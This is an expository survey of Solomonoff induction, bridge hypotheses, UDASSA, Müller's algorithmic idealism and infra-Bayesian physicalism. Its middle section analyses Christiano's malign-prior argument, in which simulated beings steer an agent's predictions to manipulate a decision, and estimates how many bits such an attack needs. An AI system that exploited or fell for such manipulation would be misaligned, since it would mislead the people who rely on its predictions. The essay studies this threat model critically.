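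Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favours cooperation, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares single universes, and there are vastly more pairs of different agents than pairs of copies. The combined weight of the different pairs may still be larger, so the argument doesn't show that α starts high. It better explains why a long run of matching behaviour should convince the agent that the other is a copy.

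They also prove a general theorem about Solomonoff's prior. Let K be the description length, and compare the agent and its environment separately with the universe that contains both:

shared bits ≈ K(agent) + K(environment) − K(universe)

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, an environment containing a copy of it takes 1,050, and the two together take only 1,060, because one description of the program serves for both. They share about 990 bits, so the prior gives this universe about 2⁹⁹⁰ times the weight it would have if the agent and the environment were independent. By the theorem, every reference machine has agents and environments that share arbitrarily many bits. An agent's beliefs about itself and about its world are therefore never fully independent under Solomonoff's prior. How strongly a particular agent's choices bear on a particular neighbour depends on the reference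 machine and on what the agent has observed.

A defender of causal decision theory can accept all of this and still defect. In every universe the agent considers, the two players choose independently, given the history. The link between their choices exists only in the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and cooperating doesn't change which one that is. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting *as if* their actions decided which universe they live in. A defender of evidential decision theory can reply that pairs of copies who reason this way score 2 points each, while pairs of causal reasoners score 1 each.

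Meulemans and colleagues also give a practical reason for their choice. Current AI models that learn from records of actions and observations estimate how probable an observation is after an action. They don't easily distinguish the effects of an action from things that merely occur with it. This is a good reason to expect evidential behaviour from agents built on such models, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is rational.

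In July 2025, Wyeth proposed combining evidential decision theory with a Solomonoff prior over programs that use a reflective oracle. One version of the embedded Bayesian agent also combines these two. The agent's own actions then come from one of its hypotheses, which removes the problem Joint AIXI had with the echo. Wyeth also indicated, without a rigorous proof, that Self-AIXI need not converge to AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues later supplied that proof and added an account of how several such agents behave together. Their main departure from Wyeth's proposal is the reflective universal inductor, though the reflective oracle remains better for agents with different priors.

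A universe with several agents produces a stream of actions and percepts for each one, but each agent's data consist only of its own stream. To use such a universe as a hypothesis, Meulemans and colleagues convert it into a *personal* universe, which outputs a single agent's stream. Its program must pick out that agent and translate events in the shared world into the agent's percepts, and these instructions add to the program's length.

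## Linking a physical model to what the agent perceives, 1998 to 2014

An agent needs extra instructions to make predictions from a physical theory, just as it does from a model of a universe with several agents. Even a perfect simulation of the world of Emmy, the robot with a camera, never outputs a frame from her camera, because none of the simulation's code refers to a camera.

A physical hypothesis that predicts her frames therefore has three parts. The *physics* consists of the laws and the starting conditions. The *bridge hypothesis* links physical states to percepts, for example by treating a charge above some threshold as a white pixel. The *pointer* gives the place in the simulated world where the program should read those states. The prior weight depends on the sum of their lengths:

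total length = length of physics + length of bridge + length of pointer

For example, if the physics takes 5,000 bits, the bridge 800 and the pointer 200, the total is 6,000 bits. If the physics saves 100 bits per frame compared with a program that stores the frames directly, the physical hypothesis becomes shorter after sixty frames.

Solomonoff's formula does not itself divide programs into physics and a pointer. A universal computer reads one string of bits, and the shortest program might share code between the two. The sum of their separate lengths is then greater than the length of that program, but it still shows what a physical theory has to include before it can predict a percept.

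### Weighing moments of experience

An early version of this idea comes from a mailing list about theories on which every possible universe exists. In *possibilities for I and Q*, Wei Dai (1998) wanted to assign a probability to every "observer-instant", one observer's experience at one moment. He compared four options. One gave each observer-instant the full universal-prior weight of its world, but he rejected it because very short programs that simply count would contain an enormous number of observer-instants and take nearly all the probability. Dividing each world's weight equally among its observer-instants would avoid this problem but would require an exact definition of an observer. His first listed option was to encode the observer-instant itself as a string of bits and give it that string's weight under the universal prior.

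Weighing encoded observer-instants in this way became known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney's *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure* (2005) relates the weight of an experience to the universes that contain it. One way to print the string for a brain's state is to run a program of n bits that generates a universe, then a program of m bits that reads the brain's state out of that universe. The second program serves as both the bridge and the pointer. Together the two programs contribute a weight of 1/2^(n+m), and the total weight of the experience is the sum of these contributions over all universes that contain it.

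Counting programs are therefore not a problem. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print a number that encodes your present experience, but the reading program would have to store that whole number to find it. Similarly, a crystal's vibrations could be matched to any brain with a suitably chosen code, but the reading program would have to contain that code. Finney guesses that an experience contains at least gigabytes of information. For our universe, he estimates that the reading program could take less than 1,000 bits, about 300 of them to locate the brain. The visible universe has room for roughly 3 × 10⁸³ brains, so specifying one location takes about 280 bits, close to his figure.

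The pointer also has much of the effect Dai wanted from dividing a world's weight among its observers. The more observers a world has, the longer the pointer to any one of them, so each gets less weight without anyone having to count them first. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney adds that an experience has more weight if exact copies of it occur in more places.

The theory has some strange consequences, such as giving more weight to the experiences of a large, slow brain than to those of a small, fast one, because the large brain is easier to find. Finney tentatively accepts this, and concludes that moving one's mind to a tiny, fast computer might be like taking a large chance of dying. *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the theory, points out that a person near a natural reference point would have more weight than someone farther away, and that a person's weight could change during a walk in the park.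 It also considers a brain simulation that runs on encrypted data while the key is in another galaxy. A program could still read off the experience by finding the key, but the extra pointer to the key would lower the experience's weight.

Finney thought quantum mechanics posed the most serious problem. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe splits into branches, so the pointer must also specify a branch. He estimated that this could take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ bits, far more than storing the experience directly. He didn't want to reject many worlds on such speculative grounds, and hoped that the branches had some structure that would shorten the pointer.

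Dai later turned against UDASSA. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he describes someone who must say whether a certain outcome occurred, knowing that a right answer will support their survivors. UDASSA makes this person 91 per cent sure that it did, because of how many copies of them exist where it occurred. But answering "no" would support the survivors in nine times as many universes, so Dai would answer "no". He cares about how much weight the results of his choice have, not how many copies of him make it. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) worries about a machine built on UDASSA, because no evidence could persuade it that something uncomputable exists. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reflective oracles, arrived at UDASSA independently in 2011.

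UDASSA also doesn't predict what an observer will experience next, because it gives every moment its own weight but has no rule for which later moment continues the present one. Dai had noticed this in 1998, when he set aside questions of the form "Will I observe X?" because he saw no way to test the answers. A camera's stream avoids the difficulty, since the order of the frames is part of the data.

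### A theory of everything that predicts nothing

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses a camera as his observer because anyone can check whether two files contain the same bits, while it can be hard to settle whether a person has had a certain experience.

Hutter's most extreme example of a physical theory is a string of all the whole numbers written in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). Any finite history of a universe can be coded as a binary number, so the string contains a complete record of ours. A program of a few lines can print it. But Hutter calls it a theory of nothing, because to predict anything from it you have to know where in the string you are, and specifying that place takes as many bits as writing out the history.

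His remedy is to count the observer as part of the theory. If a program q generates a universe and a program s extracts the observations o from it, then

o = U(s, U(q))

where U is the reference machine. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, Hutter chooses the one with the smallest length(q) + length(s). The program s covers both the observer's location and what it can perceive, so it too combines the bridge and the pointer.

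Models of the planets are a small example of this trade-off. Ptolemy's model puts the Earth at the centre and describes the planets' positions in the sky almost directly. The model with the Sun at the centre has simpler orbits, but s must convert them into what an astronomer on a moving Earth would see. If the simpler orbits shorten the description by 500 bits and the conversion adds 200, the Sun-centred model has a 300-bit advantage before predictive accuracy is taken into account.

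Hutter also estimates how many extra bits a theory needs if it places humans at an ordinary location instead of the centre of the world. About 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so naming the Sun takes 75 bits. Naming the Earth among eight planets takes another 3, and naming one person among seven billion takes 33, which makes 111 bits in total. He guesses that a program for all known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth of that length. The 111 bits therefore seem a small addition to a theory that covers so much.

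However, the 111 bits cover only the numbers on three lists. A simulation of particles doesn't list stars or people, so the program needs more code to recognise them, and Hutter doesn't estimate the length of that code. He counts random events separately. If the theory gives the observations a probability of P, recording what happened adds log₂(1/P) bits.

The right output for the bridge is less clear when the agent is a person. Hutter suggests the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that damage to the visual cortex changes what someone sees even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. He therefore has the program extract the state of the whole brain. Stored by itself, a typical state might take about a petabyte, or roughly 10¹⁶ bits, but the state of a brain that really existed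 can be described far more briefly by the laws of physics plus instructions for extracting it. Leuenberger argues that the level of detail hardly matters, because changing the resolution affects all brain states of the same kind by about the same factor. That makes the choice of output less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide that the data are brain states rather than nerve signals.

### One camera becomes two

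In two online comments in 2012, Carl Shulman considered a program that simulates a universe and outputs the frames from a robot's camera. He noted that the code for the simulation doesn't need to mention the camera, and that the extra code that reads off the frames has no effect on the simulation. Shulman compared this extra code to the mind in epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effect on physical events, and to the "psychophysical laws" of the philosopher David Chalmers. He then asked which frames Solomonoff induction would predict if someone were about to duplicate the camera.

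Suppose engineers will copy Emmy's camera, along with the computer that reads it, at noon. Copy A will face a red wall and copy B a blue one. A program that fits all the frames until noon must continue with either A or B. If "continue with A" and "continue with B" are equally long instructions, the two programs have equal weight, so red and blue each get a probability of 1/2. The physical outcome is certain, since both frames will exist. The only uncertainty is which of them continues the stream. A red frame rules out the programs that follow B.

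Now suppose copy A stands beside the tallest tower on the planet, although the tower is out of view and the two cameras are identical. If this landmark lets a program pick out A with 3 fewer bits, the program that follows A has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the one that follows B. Red then gets a probability of 8/9, and blue gets 1/9.

These odds give the two copies a higher average loss than even odds would. One copy will see red and lose 0.17 bits, and the other will see blue and lose 3.17, for an average of 1.67 bits. With even odds, each would lose 1 bit. The convergence theorem doesn't rule out the uneven forecast, because it allows a larger total error for streams that take more bits to describe, and B's stream takes 3 more. The odds also depend on the reference machine, and would favour blue on a machine with a short code for B's position.

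Shulman also asked what would happen if someone rebuilt the camera from different materials that did the same job. One program might follow the original glass and silicon, and stop outputting frames when the engineers throw them away. Another might follow whatever part currently supplies the robot with pictures. Both fit the frames so far, so their relative weight depends on which rule is shorter. The first program is refuted if the frames continue after the rebuild, but if they stop, no further percept arrives to show that it was right, which is the same difficulty AIXI has with the anvil.

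### Cai and the coloured tiles

Duplication leaves the physics alone and changes only the pointer. Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) keeps the pointer fixed and shows how complexity can move between the physics and the bridge. An imaginary agent called Cai receives four groups of colours, where C is cyan, M is magenta and Y is yellow:

CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY

Cai assumes it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, black or grey. It sees only the four tiles that touch its sides, in the order south, west, north, east. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen.

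| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| Laws | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades |
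| Next colours | CYCM | CMCM |

The hypotheses explain the cyan patch in the third position of the third group differently. Under A, the tile to the north had turned black, while under B it was grey and only looked cyan, which makes the laws much simpler. They also differ about tiles that Cai can't see. By the fourth group, both hypotheses have a grey tile in the top right corner, but B has another in the top left. Applying B's law once more moves grey to the tile west of Cai, which should then look magenta. Under A, that tile stays white and looks yellow.

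Suppose the laws take 30 bits in A and 12 in B, while the bridge takes 8 bits in A and 20 in B. The totals are 38 and 32 bits, so B has 2⁶ = 64 times the prior weight of A. If these were the only two hypotheses, Cai would assign CMCM a probability of about 98.5 per cent. A reasoner who compared only the bridges would prefer A.

Bensinger warns against two extremes. If the bridge can be arbitrarily complicated, the universe might be a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. The apricot's physics is short, but the bridge has to contain all the data, so this hypothesis fails for the same reason as Hutter's string of numbers. The opposite mistake is to insist on a trivial bridge, so that whatever exists is just what the agent experiences. The world then becomes a series of objects shaped like the agent's percepts. Cai's world would consist of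 coloured patches, with no hidden corners from which a grey tile could arrive.

Adding the two lengths penalises both extremes only if there are enough data. Cai has seen sixteen patches, each in one of three possible colours, and a plain list of them takes about 25 bits, fewer than either hypothesis. Solomonoff induction would start to favour a world of tiles only after a longer stream, when the laws had saved more bits than it takes to state them.

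Cai also needs a bridge to its own hardware. No single tile could carry out Cai's reasoning, so its model of itself must be wrong or incomplete. Bensinger imagines a machine that examines itself under a microscope and finds transistors with positive and negative voltages. It would still have to work out whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0 in the data it reasons from. He argues that designers shouldn't build in a fixed bridge, because they aren't certain which one is correct and the hardware may change.

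### Predictions steered from a simpler universe

Each bit needed to specify the bridge and pointer halves the weight of the true physics, which raises the relative weight of programs that produce the same frames in some other way. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts Christiano's 2016 argument that living beings might deliberately control the output of some of these programs.

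The argument starts from the premise that a lawful universe may take few bits to describe. Mark Xu's restatement, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of the Game of Life. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it and discover its laws. They might realise that people in other universes could use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own universe is part of that prior. Some short program runs their universe and prints the colour of one cell at every thousandth step, so anyone who controls that cell controls what the program prints.

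The beings could then simulate other universes and look for someone like Emmy who is about to rely on the universal prior. They would make their cell reproduce all the frames her camera has recorded so far, so that the program fits her data. When she faced the important decision, they would write whatever further frames made her act as they wished.

Such a program could be shorter than the true hypothesis because it doesn't have to contain Emmy's bridge or her full pointer. The beings work out how her camera encodes pictures, so the program only has to read their cell. They also copy only streams that someone will use for an important decision, which excludes most of the places where a camera could be. If a million streams qualify, naming one takes about 20 bits, compared with 111 for Hutter's pointer to a single person. The beings gain no comparable advantage from the length of Emmy's physics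 if they choose which universes to imitate in proportion to the universal prior.

One objection is that the beings would have to guess how the program turns cells into output. For every program that prints 1 when the cell is black, an equally short one prints 0, and no experiment inside their universe could reveal which is running. Christiano replied that they don't need to know. If they write Emmy's frames in one code, the programs that read it the other way won't fit her data, but the rest will. The beings can also write in many places at once.

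Another doubt arises because no computer can calculate the universal prior. The beings must therefore understand it well enough to manipulate it without being able to use it themselves. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether they could do one without the other. A reply argues that such gaps are common, because methods for solving the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. That is true of many computable problems, but it doesn't show that the beings could predict someone who consults an uncomputable prior. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* later gave the argument some credence, with many reservations.

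### How many bits each side needs

Christiano suggested that beings who steer predictions might have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior weight of all programs that do anything interesting. That corresponds to a penalty of about 20 to 30 bits. A critic who debated him estimated the penalty for each step: 18 bits for the beings to evolve, 18 for the output not to have started before they are ready, 40 for them to control it successfully, 15 for them to decide to copy important streams and 5 for them to decide to distort those streams. The total is 96 bits, though the range for the third step alone was 18 to 150.

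The critic compared the steering program with one that contains no scheming beings. The second program searches all universes directly for streams that matter to important decisions, and continues them without manipulation. Its estimated length is 30 bits, which would give it 2⁶⁶ times the weight of the steering program.

With a million important streams, the honest search takes 30 + 20 = 50 bits and the steering program takes 96 + 20 = 116. The ordinary physical hypothesis takes 111 bits for the pointer plus the length of the bridge, so it is still the longest of the three if the bridge takes more than 5 bits. The safety of the predictions then depends on whether the honest search is really that short. Thirty bits seems too few to define an important decision in every possible universe, and the critic's own range went up to 100.

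| What the program has to specify | Estimated bits | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | 160,000, or perhaps 16,000 (Hutter) | The reference machine |
| One person's place in the universe | 111 (Hutter) | Having lists of stars, planets and people already |
| How to read off one moment of experience | Under 1,000 (Finney) | Not having to specify a quantum branch |
| Beings who steer the output | 20 to 30 (Christiano) or 96 (his critic) | Whether they would try, and could control a place that is simple to read |
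| A direct search for important streams | 30 (his critic) | How briefly a program can define importance |

All these figures are guesses, and changing the reference machine could shift any of them by more than they differ from each other. Domination gives a firmer limit on the damage the beings can do. If the true physics takes 16,000 bits and the bridge and pointer another 1,000, M's total loss can exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most about 17,000 bits, however many beings try to interfere. A forecast that gives the true outcome a chance of one in a thousand adds about ten bits to the loss, so M could make at most about 1,700 such forecasts where the true hypothesis was certain of the outcome, though the beings might need only one, at the moment of an important decision.

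## Two theories without a separate link between physics and perception, 2017 to 2026

The three-part hypothesis describes a physical world and adds a bridge and a pointer to connect it to an agent's percepts. Two theories try to do without this added connection. The physicist Markus Müller, who had earlier tried to rank universal computers, starts from the observer and derives the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel start from the world, and the agent finds itself there as one of the computations the world runs.

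### A law for the next observation

*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller's latest account of his theory, begins in 2048 with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor laughs and replies that there is a human being here now, that there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that these are all the facts. Outsiders could not settle the question by experiment, because the simulated person will remember the hospital and report having woken up whether or not the patient did.

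Müller thinks the question must have an answer, because something will happen to the patient next and something must determine what. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, proposes a law for this. An *observer state* is a string of bits that contains all the information in an observer at one moment, including memories the observer isn't aware of. If the state is now x, the next state is x with one more bit b added, and the probability of b is

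P(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

This is Solomonoff's forecast, rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to 1. On the small machine described earlier, the rescaled forecast after three 0s was 90 per cent for another 0. Solomonoff treats this number as how strongly a reasoner should expect another 0. If that machine were Müller's reference machine, an observer in state 000 would have a 90 per cent chance of being in state 0000 next, whatever it expected. Müller gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table, which will probably experience falling next even if it is too simple to have any beliefs.

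Solomonoff's reasoner uses M to predict a world it doesn't know. Müller assumes no world behind the observations, so in his theory M is the only fundamental law.

### How a world appears

Müller then has to explain why observers seem to live among planets and stones that obey laws. Solomonoff's convergence theorem is not enough, because it assumes that a computable source produces the data. In Müller's theory, the data follow M itself, which no program can compute.

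He first shows that regularities tend to last. Suppose a program checks whether a state has some property, such as being at least 90 per cent 1s, and every state so far has passed. At each step there is some probability that the next state will be the first to fail. As in the sunrise puzzle, these probabilities have a finite sum, at most about 14 (plus a constant) if the regularity takes 20 bits to describe. The theorem also covers "gruesome" regularities that reverse after a billion bits, but these take longer to describe, so the limit on the sum is higher.

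Müller's main theorem, which he now calls *inverse Solomonoff induction*, concerns whole worlds, each described by a complete set of probabilistic laws, rather than separate regularities. Let μ be any computable source, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the observer's chances come to match those of μ in the long run.

The proof combines the convergence theorem with domination. The convergence theorem implies that M's forecasts approach μ's on a set of streams to which μ gives probability 1. Domination implies that M gives this set a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)). If μ has a ten-bit program, the observer's future therefore has at least about one chance in a thousand of coming to follow μ's probabilities.

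This is less surprising if we think of the computer fed with coin tosses. Apart from the rescaling, a stream that follows M looks like the output of a randomly chosen program. If the first tosses spell out a short program, that program produces everything that follows, using the later tosses only as random numbers.

Most of what such a program does may never appear in its output. An observer who wants to predict the next bit should model the rest of the computation, which Müller identifies with the external world. If a brick falls on the observer's foot, the brick is part of that computation and the pain is part of the output. The program's rules are the laws of nature. An observer who calculates backwards finds simpler and simpler states until the program's start, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. He doesn't claim that a physical computer runs this program somewhere.

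The bridge and pointer still add to the description length, because K(μ) includes the instructions for reading the observer's state out of the computation. Hutter's theory of everything likewise adds the length of the world's program to the length of those instructions. But Müller doesn't need an additional fact that links a world to an observer, because his theory starts with the observer's stream and treats a world as whatever simple process would produce it.

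The theorem guarantees very little for a world like ours. If our physics and one person's place in it take 17,000 bits to describe, the guaranteed probability is 2⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, while an endless row of 0s or a stream of fair coin tosses takes only a few bits to describe. Müller answers a related objection, that people observe very complicated things, by pointing out that simple laws can have complicated results because the computer's random bits don't count toward the length of its program. This explains why an observer's record can be long and complicated, but not why it contains galaxies instead of noise. A defender could add that nobody in a world of pure noise would be able to ask the question, but the theory has no rule for identifying the states of observers who can ask it. Müller also doesn't know whether an observer is certain to end up in *some* computable world.

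### When two observers share a world

Müller uses the example of two guinea pigs, Alice and Bob. The laws of Alice's world give probabilities for what will happen to Bob's brain. But Bob's state is also a string of bits, so by the postulate, M gives the probabilities for what Bob himself will experience next. The two sets of probabilities could differ. Alice might be almost certain to see Bob watch tomorrow's sunrise, while Bob is likely to experience something else.

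*Law without law* proves that the two sets of probabilities converge if Bob's record keeps growing and he never forgets anything. Alice's world and the rule for finding Bob's state in it are both computable, so together they form a computable source for Bob's record. By the convergence theorem, M's forecasts approach the probabilities in Alice's world as the record gets longer. Bob's memories eventually contain enough evidence to infer Alice's world, and under M his experience continues as it would in that world. In this sense Alice and Bob share an objective reality, although the theory did not assume one.

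The agreement can fail if Bob's state is too simple. Suppose the laws of Alice's world and Bob's place in it take 17,000 bits to describe, but Bob's state takes only 1,000. A program that stores Bob's state and continues it differently can then be much shorter than the description of Alice's world, so M may assign the other continuation a higher probability. Müller offers this comparison as a reasonable conjecture, not a theorem. He first called such a Bob a *probabilistic zombie* and later a *changeling*.

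When Bob is a probabilistic zombie, the Bob that Alice sees is a very unlikely continuation of the earlier Bob, who has probably gone on to experience something else. The Bob she sees still has an observer state, and has experiences if such states normally do. He is therefore different from a philosophical zombie, which would be a physical copy of a person without any experience.

Intervention can also create a changeling. Charlie lives in a simulated world on someone's desk. The owner places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house, and on the screen Charlie is astonished. But Charlie's state just before this contained no sign of a rabbit, and what she experiences next depends only on that state, so she will most likely experience an ordinary day without one.

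### Boltzmann brains and copies

In some cosmological models, the universe is so large that random fluctuations of matter form brains with false memories of a life on Earth. Physicists call them *Boltzmann brains*. Most would soon experience something chaotic or fall apart. In Müller's example, 10⁹⁰ of them are in exactly the same state as Bob, a person living on a planet. If Bob gives equal weight to being any one of them or the person on the planet, he should expect chaos next.

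Müller identifies Bob with the state itself, and treats the brain on the planet and the fluctuations as only places where that state occurs. He therefore considers it meaningless to ask which of them Bob is. The remaining question is which bits come next, and the answer depends on which short programs could have produced Bob's record.

One program might search the universe in a simple pseudo-random order and print the states of the brains it finds. It is short, but it would almost never print Bob's record, because fluctuations produce every other record too. A larger universe wouldn't help, since it would also contain more brains in other states. Another program might search for a fluctuation with Bob's record, but it would have to store the whole record. A program that follows a creature on a planet is far more likely to produce such an orderly record, so Bob should expect another ordinary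 moment.

If this is right, cosmologists can't reject a model just because Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary ones in it. Müller treats the argument that we probably live in a simulation the same way. Even if simulated people greatly outnumber others, that gives nobody a reason to expect a programmer's face to replace the Moon.

The number of copies is also irrelevant when someone duplicates a person, because only the amount of information needed to get from the person's present state to each possible next one matters.

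### Running and stopping a simulation

*Law without law* distinguishes closed from open simulations. A closed simulation receives nothing from outside except its initial program and perhaps some random bits. If an inhabitant's record is long enough, M continues it as the simulated world would. This holds whether or not anyone runs the simulation, because the world's short program exists as a mathematical object either way. Starting the computer therefore doesn't create the inhabitant, and switching it off doesn't kill them. Müller concludes that even running a closed simulation of torture is harmless, and compares it to watching a documentary about a war.

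In an open simulation, people outside intervene or talk to the inhabitants. Over time, the best explanation of an inhabitant's record comes to include the outside world, so what people there do affects what happens to the inhabitant, and torturing the inhabitant is then a real crime. Charlie's rabbit is different because it is a single event that nothing in her record could have predicted.

The claim about closed simulations depends entirely on the postulate. Someone who thought the theory was 50% likely to be true would still have good reason not to run a simulation of torture.

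The postulate also implies that death never ends an observer's observations, because every state has a successor. Müller's rescaling makes this true by definition. If a meteorite has a 99 per cent chance of killing Bob in Alice's world, Alice has a 99 per cent chance of seeing him die, but Bob moves on to another state. Müller suspects that surviving with all one's memories is an artefact of his simplified model, in which states can only grow.

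He advises the patient to be hopeful. Waking up in a simple simulated world is more likely than waking up in a complicated paradise designed for the patient's needs. The patient may also not have needed to pay the company, since the simulated world exists mathematically anyway.

### Objections and Müller's replies

M depends on the reference machine, and Müller accepts that there is no correct one, so he counts as predictions only results that hold for every universal machine. He compares this to the change from Newton's physics to quantum theory, when physicists learned to accept that nature doesn't fix the result of every measurement. In his theory, nature doesn't fix exact probabilities either.

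This reply works well for long-run results but badly for single events. For example, the odds of red or blue for Emmy's duplicated camera change with the reference machine, so by Müller's rule the theory makes no prediction about them. Boltzmann brains are an easier case, because the advantage of the planetary explanation grows with the length of Bob's record and eventually exceeds the extra program length needed to translate between any two given machines. The patient's case is more like Emmy's, because the patient will be scanned only once.

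Another objection is that nobody has defined which bits make up an observer's state. Müller proves that relabelling the bits makes no difference, as long as a program can translate in both directions and the order in which the bits arrive stays the same. Relabelling only exchanges one reference machine for another, and he compares it to changing coordinates in relativity.

Müller also argues that it doesn't matter exactly where the observer ends, even if the observer is the whole Earth. He imagines dividing everything within a kilometre of sea level into about 10⁴⁵ cubes, each a millionth of a millimetre wide, and recording roughly what each contains. The fossils, libraries and photographs of stars in this record would let a good method of induction work out the laws of physics and predict the Earth's next state. The same should be true of a hard disc or half of a mammal's brain, if it holds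 enough data. This supports the claim that M agrees with physics for many choices of observer. But it doesn't help to decide which states have experiences, a question Müller deliberately leaves out. He compares this to computer science, which can measure the information in a digital picture without deciding whether the picture is beautiful.

Müller acknowledges that forgetting is a more serious difficulty. In his model each state contains all earlier ones, but people lose memories all the time. He is still looking for a version that allows forgetting and keeps the theorems. If forgetting were allowed, an observer who returned to exactly the same earlier state would continue as if nothing had happened in between. Müller sketches how such loops could produce correlations between distant measurements, as in quantum theory. On a standard measure, correlations that come from shared information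 can't exceed 2 and quantum ones can't exceed about 2.83, but his example reaches 4. The sketch therefore doesn't explain why correlations in nature stay within the quantum limit.

Critics also ask what predictions are worth if only the person concerned can check them. Müller replies that one theory makes both the public and the private predictions, so success with the public ones supports the rest. The theory would fail, for example, if it predicted large fluctuations in the laws of nature that nobody sees. But the support is limited, because someone who believes in an ordinary computable world and uses Solomonoff induction to study it expects the same public observations. Müller can also offer an explanation of why the world has simple laws. Another author assessed the theory in *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) and later withdrew some of the paper's stronger statements. The paper now describes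 the theory as "an active research program", not a settled solution.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Kosoy and Appel keep the external world and give the agent no special place in it. Their theory builds on *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a way to handle environments missing from the learner's hypotheses.

A Bayesian hypothesis gives every possible sequence of observations a single probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is roughly a *set* of probability distributions, and it assigns no probabilities to which of them is correct. (nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes the full definition as a generalisation of such sets.) For example, a hypothesis might be that every second digit repeats the one before it, with nothing assumed about the other digits. The set contains every distribution under which this rule always holds. Emmy could use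 the rule without explaining the other digits, the task that could distort Joint AIXI's forecasts. Such partial hypotheses suit an agent that is much smaller than its world.

The distributions in an agent's set can give an action different expected values, so the agent uses the lowest. If a lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, the agent values it at 0.3 and prefers a guaranteed payment of 0.4.

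### Which computations does the world run?

Each hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. The physical state can consist of particles in one hypothesis and coloured cells in another. A procedure called the *bridge transform* derives from each hypothesis which computations the physical world carries out.

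A device in Emmy's world calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, then lights a green lamp if it is even or a red one if it is odd. There is a stone nearby. Emmy hasn't done the calculation, so her hypothesis allows both answers.

| Object | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Does it run the calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Green lamp | Red lamp | Yes |
| Stone | The same stone | The same stone | No |

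Roughly, the world runs a computation if a different result would have required a different physical state. Only one result is mathematically possible, but the test has to compare it with another, so the hypothesis must allow both without assigning them probabilities. The test fails with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, for which the bridge transform implies that nearly every program is always running.

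Emmy finds herself in the world by applying the test to her own program, G, which takes the series of camera frames so far and returns an action. Suppose that in some hypothetical world, a robot's arm goes left if G returns "left" for a certain series of frames, and right if G returns "right". Then that world runs G on those frames. The hypothesis implies where she is and what she perceives, without a rule that a certain voltage in her camera means a white pixel. If two robots run G on the same frames, she doesn't have to decide which one she is.

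This also lets her represent her own destruction. If an anvil falls on the only computer that runs G, the world doesn't run G on any later frames. AIXI's hypotheses could not represent this.

To choose an action, Emmy compares what would follow if G returned "left" with what would follow if it returned "right". Her hypotheses must also leave her choice open. If one of them fixed her action, any other choice would contradict it, and the contradiction would count as the best possible outcome under the theory's rules. This resembles the five-and-ten problem.

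### Closing the opening for manipulation

Under Solomonoff's prior, beings in another universe who steered predictions benefited from the length of Emmy's bridge and pointer. Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describe a universe from outside, and the same bridge transform finds the agent in all of them, so no hypothesis becomes longer because its agent is hard to locate.

In a made-up example, the true physics takes 16,000 bits to describe, and the bridge and pointer take another 1,000. A rival universe, whose inhabitants simulate Emmy, takes 16,300 bits, plus 10 to read their output. Under Solomonoff's prior, the rival hypothesis is shorter by 690 bits. Without the bridges and pointers, the true hypothesis is shorter by 300 bits.

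Removing the bridge takes away one advantage of a manipulative hypothesis, but the hypothesis would still have an advantage if the rival universe had much simpler laws. A universe that took 5,000 bits to describe would still have a shorter description than the true one, and it would also run G if its inhabitants simulated Emmy.

The hypothesis still has to relate computations to physical states, which could be seen as a hidden bridge. But it uses one general definition for every program in every world, so none of it is specifically about Emmy's camera. Emmy now needs to know her own program, though. She also has to work out how a world would differ if that program returned something else, which could be much harder than describing where a camera is.

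### An agent that can't want a computation to stop

The original theory has a strange restriction called the *monotonicity* requirement. An agent may prefer that more computations run, or be indifferent, but it can never prefer that fewer run.

The restriction comes from combining the bridge transform with worst-case reasoning. The transform can establish that a computation is running, but it can't rule out that others are running too. Suppose Emmy wants to stop a computation that amounts to someone suffering. Whatever she does, her hypotheses allow that it is still running somewhere, so in the worst case all her actions look equally bad in this respect. If she values computations only positively, the worst case is that only the computations the transform has established are running. Her actions can affect which ones those are, so she has a basis for choosing between actions.

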